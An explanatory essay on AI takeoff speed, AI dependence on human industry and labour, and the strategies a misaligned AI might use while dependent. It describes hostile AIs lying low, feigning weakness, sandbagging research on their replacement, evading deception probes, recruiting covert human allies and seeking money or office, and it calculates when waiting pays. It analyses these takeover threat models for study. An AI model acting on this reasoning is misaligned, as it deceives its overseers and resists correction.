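In a written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how to describe takeoff speed. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, since AI would have its large effects longer before superintelligence. Yudkowsky found this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects to be further in the future. Both can be right, since they measure from different dates.

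A gap could still open if the value of resources changed suddenly. In a comment under Grace's notes, Christiano describes how a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if its particular kind of AI research abruptly became the only thing that mattered. He thought this was not very likely, and that it would surprise people only if they had failed to see the change coming. In a later comment posted with *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he gave a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a fast takeoff by his own economic definition, up from 30 per cent. Nearly all of this was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he put the chance of a truly sudden jump below 10 per cent.

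On the day Christiano's essay appeared, Grace (2018) published a collection of reasons to expect such a jump. She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject took the possibility seriously. She also thought an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump, though this seemed less likely to her.

### Elephants and mice

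All these arguments assume that greater intelligence brings greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases had come earlier in evolution without any such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it was more like an elephant facing a mouse.

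One of Grace's readers argued that people 20,000 years ago had brains like ours but abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. The reader attributed the change to the accumulation of writing, tools and knowledge. Another replied that Stone Age people had still spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

Davis's objection doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak. A superintelligence would start with most of what people have written down, so it wouldn't need to spend 20,000 years inventing writing and metalwork. But people also accumulated mines, ports and power stations, and knowing how these work wouldn't give an AI the use of them. Human evolution offers no obvious parallel to an AI that starts with our knowledge but none of our equipment.

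Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses a similar idea as a formula. He works in research at the drug company Pfizer, and he divides an agent's effect on the world into three parts:

effect = I × K × C + K × C + C

*I* is intelligence, *K* is useful knowledge, and *C* is control, the actions that the agent's permissions, tools and physical access allow. All three range from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers the effects of authority alone, which even a foolish dictator can have.

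An agent with *I* = 0.2, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.1 has an effect of 0.196. Making it five times as intelligent raises its effect by about a third, to 0.26. Giving it five times as much control instead raises its effect fivefold, to 0.98. On this view, a superintelligence with little control would have good reason to seek money or office, since both would increase *C*.

Luuk doesn't present the formula as a measured law, and it isn't sufficient evidence by itself. Every term contains *C*, so control was bound to matter most. The scale also stops at 1, which excludes an AI whose intelligence would exceed that limit. And the formula separates control from intelligence, although a clever agent can often gain control by persuasion or hacking. Luuk considers gaining control as a separate step, which may be fast or slow. The formula does show that Yudkowsky's scenario depends on this step, because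 his AI starts with almost no control and gains a great deal of it in a week.

### Thirteen tests, but how long is a test?

Luuk also ran a simulation to find out how much time intelligence saves. His agent has to improve its abilities by testing hypotheses, 100 of which are real possibilities. It can't test some of them until it has confirmed others, much as nobody could test a jet engine before anyone could make its alloys. In most versions he adds "noise", hypotheses that never lead to improvement.

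Intelligence in the simulation is a number, β, which is the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis and doesn't just pick one at random. For an ordinary agent β is 0.1, and for a superintelligent one it is 0.9. Each test takes the same time whoever runs it. If *r* is the share of available hypotheses that would lead to an improvement, the agent's chance of picking one of them is

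β + (1 − β) × r

If half the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 95 per cent of the time and the ordinary agent 55 per cent of the time, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If 5 per cent are useful, the chances are 90.5 and 14.5 per cent, and the superintelligent agent is about 6 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage rises towards a limit of 9 times (0.9 / 0.1).

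Luuk ran each version 100 times. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every improvement it could. One unit is the time a digital test takes, and a physical test takes 100 units.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most knowledge available, no noise | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses added for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
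| Digital, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with compulsory approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with compulsory approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows lead to what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. On the easy task, intelligence can't save much time, because even an ordinary agent soon finds what works. On the noisy task, the superintelligent agent has a much larger advantage, but only because the ordinary agent wastes so much time. The superintelligent agent needs about 13 steps, compared with about 12 on the easy task. A large advantage over people therefore doesn't guarantee rapid progress. Luuk concludes that anyone who expects an AI to invent decisive physical technology within days has to explain how it could finish the necessary tests in that time.

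That is a fair demand, but the dilemma is less damaging than it sounds. An AI that wants to stop depending on people needs to finish soon, which doesn't require being many times faster than they are. Thirteen tests would be over by the next morning if each took an hour, but would last more than a year if each took a month. We can't tell from the simulation which is more realistic, because its steps don't correspond to any particular number of hours.

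The model also assumes much of what is in dispute. The limit of 9 follows from Luuk's decision to give the two agents values of 0.9 and 0.1, so it isn't a discovery about superintelligence. In the model, no agent can design an experiment that settles ten questions at once, or reason its way past a test. Luuk argues that new experimental methods would need testing too, but he concedes that better instruments could make all later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out. It also has no rival agents.

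He doubts that thought alone would be enough, and his reasons are historical. Archimedes, though brilliant, couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observations. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. But an AI that wants a working machine can build it and see whether it runs, without first settling a question in physics to everyone's satisfaction. How long that test takes depends on the machine. Yudkowsky chose very small machines partly because they operate so quickly. Testing a chip factory would take much longer.

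The rows with compulsory approvals bear more directly on politics. In the digital version, approvals make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long, while the ordinary agent takes only 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent wastes so little time elsewhere that it spends most of its time waiting for permission. It has to wait because Luuk didn't give it any way to flatter, pay or deceive the person who grants approval. A real AI might try all three. Luuk proposes requiring several independent approvals, so that manipulating one person achieves little. The AI would then have reason to influence whoever sets the number of approvals, which is an ordinary political aim.

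Luuk accepts one large exception. In purely digital work a test may take only a moment, so an AI could learn very quickly how to break into important systems, especially if they have no independent safeguards. Yet an AI that succeeded in this way would still have taken over existing power, in the form of data centres and electricity grids that people built and still maintain. This might give it enormous influence over governments within days, but it would still need people to do physical repairs, such as replacing electrical transformers.

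### What speed can and can't replace

A fast rise to superintelligence would immediately remove an AI's need for human expertise, so it wouldn't have to hire engineers, lawyers or financial analysts, except perhaps to sign documents. It would also have less reason to start a political career, which takes years to produce influence. But it would still need chips, electricity and cooling water, and probably more of them than before.

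Only fast manufacturing could end those needs, and it would not end them at once. Yudkowsky's AI depends on other people's laboratories for about a week. Forethought describes a less extreme possibility, in which AI research compresses a century of technological progress into a few years. An AI in that world might pay for computers and factory work for most of those years. Both AIs would want money for the same purposes, but a week's supplies might cost no more than the AI's developer already spends. To pay for several years' supplies, the AI would need a business or a very generous patron.

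Until it could protect itself, the AI would also need people not to switch it off. The shorter that period, the fewer people could intervene. If it lasted a week, they might be a handful of engineers and managers at one company, and their trust would be more useful to the AI than political office. Over several years, regulators, courts and armies could all become involved.

Some reasons for seeking money or political office don't depend on how fast the AI can build things. It might still trade with equally powerful AIs, and its goals might concern people directly. For example, an AI that wanted every country to adopt a particular constitution would still have to deal with governments, even if it could make all its own electricity.

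## How long would an AI depend on human labour and industry?

An AI would need people for as long as they ran the industries behind its computers, unless it found a very fast way to manufacture things. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to define the point at which AI could manage without people. She described the industries it would depend on, from quartz mines to data centres.

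### From the data centre to the mine

An AI runs on chips, which need a building and a constant supply of electricity. To keep running without people, AIs would have to repair all of this and eventually replace it. To make more copies of themselves, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build new data centres and power stations. In an interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Cotra added that other machines make the machines in chip factories, and so on down to raw materials.

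People still work all along this chain. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, gives some examples. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee supposes machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, but experts still have to come in at night when a machine breaks. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, found it very hard to separate the chip and energy industries from the rest of the economy, since a mine needs lorries, for instance, and lorries need tyres.

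Losing some of these workers would affect an AI much sooner than losing others. It would stop almost immediately without electricity. Without new chips, it could keep running on its old ones, probably for years, and the closure of a quartz mine would not affect it until chip factories had used up their stocks. To keep running for a few more years, an AI would therefore depend mainly on the people who run power stations and data centres, but to grow it would need nearly everyone in the chain.

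### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra defines AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely without people, using their own chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. She notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar working definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025. Her definition requires more than ability, because AIs that knew how to run every power station but still relied on people to do the work might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid after those people died.

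Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short. She thinks AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This is because they sell little that consumer regulators care about, they like new technology, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that was slow to automate. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for power stations and mines, which AI companies mostly don't own and governments already regulate closely.

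Her definition is demanding because it requires growth. At first AIs could run more copies of themselves on existing chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would then have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with their own pollution, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI could fall short of this standard and still last a long time. Suppose that 10 per cent of its chips fail every year and its robots can replace only half of those. Its stock of chips shrinks by 5 per cent a year, so it isn't self-sufficient. But after 13 years it still has more than half its chips, and that might be long enough to build better robots.

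### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, Cotra defined three thresholds that any industry might cross on the way to doing without people. Let Y(H, M) be an industry's output with both people (H) and AIs with their machines (M). Y(0, M) is its output without the people, and Y(H, 0) its output without the AIs.

- **Adequacy:** Y(0, M) > 0. The AIs can produce something by themselves, however little.
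- **Parity:** Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0). Losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** Y(0, M) > Y(H, M). Output would rise if the people left.

The following invented figures show an industry crossing all three.

| Stage | AIs alone | People alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Parity | 40 | 20 | 100 |
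| Supremacy | 105 | 20 | 100 |

Farming is still in the first row. Although farmers would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their crop without machines, the machines would produce nothing without farmers. Computer chess is in the last row because a human partner can only slow the computer down.

Cotra applies the thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations, giving six milestones. She thought AIs were very close to adequacy in research and would probably reach it within a couple of years. She expected parity in research about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from a company that makes research software, gives her date for research parity as early 2030.

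Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency. Cotra had said in January that self-sufficiency might come within five years and was more likely than not to come within ten, by early 2036. She expected parity and supremacy in production to follow mainly from using AI in more places and building more machines for it to operate. Elicit's guess for automating the whole production chain is earlier, perhaps 2032.

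Research comes first in this sequence because it happens mostly on computers. Once one AI can do a researcher's job, its developer can run copies on every spare chip it has, whereas an AI that can do an electrician's job still needs a robot at each site. Forethought similarly expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A company that reached supremacy in research could therefore still need human electricians after it had stopped needing human researchers.

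Automated research should also make automated production easier. Cotra expects the resulting AIs to need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run a mine. That would help with the know-how, but someone would still have to build the robots.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. Lee's median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. But he also said he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary thinking ability within ten years, so most of the disagreement is about the physical world.

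The answer depends partly on how well robots can use their hands. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Collier cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

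Cotra suspects that the main problem with today's humanoid robots is their software. If she is right, better software could make existing bodies much more useful. Denain and Rivière (2026) offer some support in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. They say that software has often made up for poor robot hardware, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs. The difficulty of building good hands therefore seems a weak reason to expect a delay of decades.

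Repair is a better one. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Once production is steady,

working robots = robots built per year × years each robot lasts

If factories build a million robots a year, 10 million will be at work if each lasts ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasts a week. An AI that needed millions of robots would therefore have to make them durable as well as build them in large numbers, unless repairs were quick and cheap.

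Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching other robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's small delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of engineering work, maintenance and low profits. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

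These are useful warnings, but a robot that delivers lunches has to cost less than the person it replaces, whereas an AI company that couldn't get enough chips might pay far more to automate a chip factory. Collier made this point about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for most of the leading AI developers. Lee doubted that replacing TSMC's workers would make its factories run much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, which is difficult partly because too few people are trained to staff them.

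Workers have *tacit knowledge*, know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra gives two answers. Companies would profit from training AIs on exactly this knowledge, so the AIs might already have it. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. The first answer works best in a slow takeoff, when AIs spend years working beside the experts. After a very fast takeoff, a superintelligence would have to learn mostly from textbooks and trial and error, or persuade the experts to teach it.

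The disagreement is widest over biological or microscopic machines. Cotra thinks superintelligent AIs might never need an army of robots, because they could direct laboratory research that led to a partly biological version of Yudkowsky's self-copying machines. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee compares the human body to a bird. He says that aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way eventually, though it might take decades.

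Lee and Cotra roughly agree on what would settle the argument about robots. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If robotics improved quickly but factories built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job while a person does the rest. Cotra would become more pessimistic if general-purpose robot software stopped improving, or if automation of any kind failed to spread through the chip and power industries.

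### How fast could robots multiply?

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate they would build about 64,000 in 2026. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an AI-assisted tracker of predictions, cites a forecast of roughly 50,000. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms are a more mature market, with about 570,000 produced in 2025 and a doubling time of around eight years.

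They then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. The first step would be building new factories, which takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and current production could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

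Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. New industries take time to build even with plenty of money. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, with the government paying.

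An AI that needed 30 million robot bodies would have them in three years at 10 million a year, if they lasted that long. If each robot lasted only one year, it would never have more than 10 million. People would also have to build the first robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, followed by 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

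Their figures assume that ordinary human managers are in charge, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligent manager might do better, and robots that built robots could start an industrial takeoff. Forethought thinks explosive industrial growth would probably follow once AI could do research. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double. At that rate, if automated industry began at a thousandth of the size an AI needed, it would have to double ten times, which would take about ten years, but if it began at an eighth of that size, it would need only about three.

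The initial stock of automated equipment therefore matters almost as much as its growth rate, and people determine the size of that stock. An AI trying to end its dependence sooner would have good reason to get human industry to build as much of this equipment as possible first.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions?

An AI could become much less dependent on people long before it was self-sufficient. In the debate, Cotra and Lee consider an AI that relies on unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, so none of them needs to understand chip-making. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people tolerated it, though he hopes they wouldn't.

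Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do most of the work, leaving only thousands of jobs for people. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, and at one point says tens of millions. He argues that the jobs robots can't do are scattered around the world, so one group of workers living in one place couldn't do them all.

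The AI would need more people if the work left to humans were spread across many sites. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 30 million people currently do the necessary work, and robots take over 99 per cent of every job. If people could do the remaining work in one place, 300,000 of them would be enough. But if it is spread over 200,000 mines, substations and factories, and each needs five people to cover every shift, the AI needs a million people, most of whom would be on standby most of the time.

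An AI might need fewer workers if it redesigned machines to fail less often, or sent people to repair them only when necessary. It would also need fewer if it stayed small. Cotra has in mind a population of millions of AIs, whereas a single AI with one data centre and a large store of spare parts might need very few people for several years.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object, though neither had data. Cotra wants someone to count the people each stage of AI production still requires and track how that number changes.

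The number of workers an AI depends on affects what kind of power it would need. An AI directing tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries through earpieces would also have to feed them, house them and keep order. It would need something like the existing economy to continue, with its wages, contracts and police, and would have good reason to want both money and influence over governments. An AI that needed a thousand workers could employ them through one company. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were coerced or willing to help might be enough for an AI takeover.

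### A long wait after a fast takeoff

Several forecasts imply that AI would still need people for some time after surpassing them. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expected that in the early 2030s AIs would beat the best human experts at any computer-based task. She thought they might then need only a year or two to automate the production of more AIs, using human labour to build their first robots.

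Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, seems to expect a slightly longer gap. According to *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an online summary of one of his posts, his median date is mid-2032 for AI that outperforms top experts and late 2034 for parity in "AI Stack + Conflict", about two and a half years later. Since adequacy comes before parity, AIs might be able to survive alone somewhat sooner.

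Lee's numbers allow a far longer wait. If AIs had the necessary intelligence in ten years and became self-sufficient at his median of fifty, they would depend on people for four decades. (Subtracting one person's median dates gives only a rough idea of the gap they expect.)

None of these gaps depends on how quickly the AI became superintelligent, and a sudden rise could make the wait longer. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives a little under a 30 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. In Denain and Rivière's cautious version of the current trend, factories would be building about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If production kept doubling every nine months, it would reach about half a million a year by the end of 2028, far fewer than the tens of millions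 of workers in Cotra's guess. A superintelligence that emerged then would depend on almost the same workforce as AIs do now.

If AI ability took until 2040 to reach that level, companies would have twelve more years to automate mines and chip factories with weaker systems. Cotra similarly says that the longer the necessary abilities take to arrive, the more automated industry will already be. A slow takeoff could therefore leave the first superintelligence less dependent on people than a fast one would.

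### Surviving is harder than doing harm

An AI could be dangerous before it is self-sufficient. Cotra chose her definition because AIs that killed every human before they could manage alone would also destroy themselves. An AI that wants to keep running therefore has a strong reason not to cause human extinction before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the *AI 2027* scenario, in which machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029 and a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, because by then it could survive without them.

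Depending on human labour wouldn't stop AIs from taking control away from people. Cotra thinks that AIs could plausibly take over the world and firmly hold it while still relying on people for important physical work. Such AIs would want power stations to stay open and their workers to stay alive, but they might not let those workers vote on anything important.

An AI might also cause a disaster because it didn't care about surviving or misjudged what it needed. If its only goal were to win a war, it would have no reason to care whether anyone could repair the electricity grid afterwards. An AI that wrongly believed its robots could run a chip factory might discover the mistake only after the people who could have corrected it were dead. Attacking a power grid takes far less equipment than running one, so the time an AI needs to become self-sufficient is a poor guide to when it could do serious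 damage.

Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency as a sign that a misaligned AI is trying to take over. Robot factories and power stations are hard to hide, which should help. But ordinary companies will be building them too, and an AI that persuaded its owners to automate a factory as a step towards takeover could look just like one trying to save them money.

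## What would an AI do if it depended on people for years?

An AI that needed human workers for several years could use that time in at least four ways. It could earn money and win influence openly, or it could do so in secret. It could do the work people gave it and wait until it was strong enough to do something else. Or it could run things well enough that people handed it control, in which case it would hardly need a plan. A clever AI might do all four at different times.

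A slow takeoff makes money and political office useful for longer, but an AI that expects to become much stronger has a reason to leave both alone for now. The speed of takeoff therefore doesn't determine by itself whether an AI would seek them.

### Why not lie low?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that reason in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build a powerful enough weapon. Two doublings take a year, so its best strategy is to lie low for a year. If people would switch it off once they knew how close it was, it can pretend to be weaker than it is. (IQ doesn't really work on a scale like this, but the argument only needs the AI's ability to keep rising.)

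An AI in this position has little use for money of its own. Its developer already pays for the computers it runs on and the research that improves it, and someone might notice if it tried to get rich or win over a minister. So in a slow takeoff, the AI might behave very well for several years and make no attempt to gain wealth. People couldn't infer much from that, because a loyal AI and a patient hostile one would behave the same way.

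Waiting helps an AI only if that same AI grows stronger. Developers usually replace one model with another, and the new one may have different goals. An AI that expects its developer to retire it in six months gains nothing from a later system's IQ of 800.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional AI called Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that might lead to its replacement, and it designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. Even a patient AI may therefore need to influence what its developer builds next. That takes office politics inside a single company, which is a much smaller undertaking than national politics.

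Waiting also gives people time to get better at inspecting AIs. Agent-4's developers use probes, which search an AI's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes raise alarms, but the developers can't tell whether the alarms are false. With several more years they might find out, so an AI that waits is relying on its abilities improving faster than their tools.

### How rivals shorten the wait

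Waiting becomes a worse bet if other AIs are growing too. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when it expects its overall chance of success to be highest, even if that chance is slim.

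A small invented calculation shows how this works. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it acts this month, p′ its chance if it acts next month, and q the chance that a rival ruins its plans in between. Waiting is better if

p′ × (1 − q) > p

Suppose another month of growth would raise the AI's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent. It should wait unless q is more than about 17 per cent. If a month would instead raise its chance from 50 to 52 per cent, it should wait only if q is less than about 4 per cent. AIs in a close race would therefore become less willing to wait as their progress slowed, even if they were already very capable.

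The calculation leaves out what the AI would get if it never acted. If it could achieve half of what it wanted by working for people, a 10 per cent chance of achieving everything would be a bad gamble. An AI might also aim for much less than control of the world. Sotala suggests that an AI that turned against its developers might only want more freedom to act and some protection from stronger AIs. Such an AI would have good reason to want money early, to pay for computers that its developers couldn't switch off.

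Rivalry between countries could also cut the wait short. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander considers what China might do if it knew that America would have superintelligence three months earlier. It might attack American data centres, or the two countries might agree on a joint project. Either way, an AI lying low in one of those data centres could lose its chance.

Sotala also doubts that an AI would always hold back until it could dominate the world. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI might gain this advantage without being superintelligent if it had one "crucial capability", such as skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. How much skill it would need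 depends on the defences it faced.

People have reached a similar level of power through politics. In 1920 Adolf Hitler was making speeches in Munich beer halls, and by 1945 the war he started had killed tens of millions. Holding office can also be a crucial capability because, as Sotala points out, a person of ordinary intelligence who is authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

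However, an AI that wasn't yet self-sufficient would put itself at risk by attacking, so it would need an unusual reason to attack. Sotala describes a case in which many developers build AIs that are hostile but not yet very capable, and each AI suspects that a stronger one exists elsewhere. Several attack even though they expect to fail, because they think waiting would be worse, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Money and political power would hardly matter to these AIs, because they wouldn't expect to last long enough to use them.

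### Growing rich in the open

An AI with more time might earn its power lawfully, and it wouldn't have to be smarter than people if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that around 2036 somebody develops an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. If training took as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years, the developer could then use the same machines to run 300 million copies for a year.

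Karnofsky uses figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there could be several hundred million copies. He compares this to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and to more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky thinks their economy could become at least as big as the human one.

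*AI 2027* uses smaller numbers than Karnofsky. In its scenario, Agent-4's developer runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, which gives them as much thinking time as 15 million people. That is still far more people than any company employs today, but the difference suggests that Karnofsky's result depends heavily on how cheap the first human-level AIs are to run.

A large AI workforce wouldn't necessarily be rich. Hundreds of millions of copies competing for the same computer-based jobs would drive down pay, and the company running them would own whatever they earned. To spend the money on its own goals, an AI would need a legal right to property, a human owner who followed its advice, or a way to take the money unnoticed.

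*Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, another essay by Alexander, includes a story in which AIs do own property. (CCF stands for "compute-centric framework", the economist-style forecasting method behind the story's assumptions.) AIs come to control most of the economy, but their goals differ so much that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. They earn money, perhaps much more than people do, and spend it within the law. Money would be more useful to an AI than the vote, because AIs probably don't get one vote each. It would be too easy to create 100 million of them before a close election.

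Alexander compares people in this story to Native Americans in the United States today, who lost a conflict and have limited access to power but live under the same laws as everyone else. He gives three reasons why a stronger group might leave a weaker one its rights. The stronger group might think taking them is wrong. The weaker group could perhaps do more damage in a fight than its remaining property is worth. Or other groups might defend the weaker group's rights because they fear being next.

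Alexander isn't sure that AIs would have moral objections. People could do enough damage to deter AIs at first, but they would lose that ability as the AIs grew stronger. He calls the last reason a wild card, because AIs might easily agree on a rule that protected every AI and no humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he consulted, gave this sort of peaceful outcome only about a 5 per cent chance.

The number of independent AIs matters. Kokotajlo expected perhaps three to ten companies to train the leading models, and he thought all copies of one model might share the same values. A world with five such groups of copies would be more like a world with five countries than one with millions of citizens. The groups could make treaties with each other without needing any law that protected minorities. If developers gave each copy somewhat different values, there might be more groups and people might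 have more room to bargain, although Kokotajlo wasn't very excited about this idea.

Gathering wealth openly therefore makes most sense for an AI that has several equals, expects courts to protect it, and will depend on people for a long time. Governments could defeat this strategy by taxing the AI's income, confiscating its property or refusing to let it own any.

### Allies and secrecy

Karnofsky argues that if everyone realised hostile AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the places where most of the AIs' servers were. He therefore expects such AIs to look for "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely.

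AIs would need human help, which they might get through payment, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. Their human allies would officially own the property the AIs used, so the authorities might struggle to see what was happening. AIs might also appear to be working for a company while using its computers for something else. In time, an AI headquarters might have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

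Karnofsky mentions that AIs might also make a deal with a government to defend their territory. A small or isolated government might find such a deal attractive if it wanted the AIs' technology.

Every human helper also makes a plan harder to keep secret. Suppose 20 people know about it, and each has a 3 per cent chance per year of exposing it. The plan has a 54 per cent chance of staying secret for one year, but only a 16 per cent chance for three. Covert methods are therefore better suited to an AI that needs a few people for a few months than to one that needs thousands for a decade.

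Other AIs could expose it too, since an AI that wanted something different from the conspirators might prefer to report them. Karnofsky considers the objection that AIs at many companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs coordinated against people, because then only the total numbers and resources on each side would matter. But he assumes that they do coordinate, because he is asking whether they could win if they tried.

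Karnofsky expects that most hostile AIs would behave well most of the time, much as people planning a revolution usually avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. A few AIs might cause trouble early without persuading the world to give up on AI. He thinks people would probably see some warning signs, but he doubts this would be enough, because populations can go from peace to civil war quite quickly once they see a chance of winning.

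### When people hand over control

An AI could avoid most of these risks if people gave it what it needed. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, one of which doesn't require any AI to escape or attack.

- **Hardware overhang:** computers become powerful enough to run human-level AI before anyone knows how to write it. When somebody finds the method, there is suddenly enough hardware for thousands or millions of AIs.
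- **Speed explosion:** AIs design faster computers, run on them, and use the extra speed to design even faster ones. This can't happen very quickly while people still have to manufacture each generation.
- **Intelligence explosion:** an AI designs a cleverer AI, which designs a cleverer one again.
- **Gradual shift of power:** people automate one job after another until AIs run large parts of society.

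An AI that had slowly become powerful through automation might later find a way to become much more intelligent. It would begin that improvement with far more resources than a new AI in a laboratory.

Sotala describes the gradual route as self-reinforcing. Firms automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or make fewer mistakes. The remaining jobs need flexibility, so firms have more and more reason to develop flexible AIs and then put them in charge.

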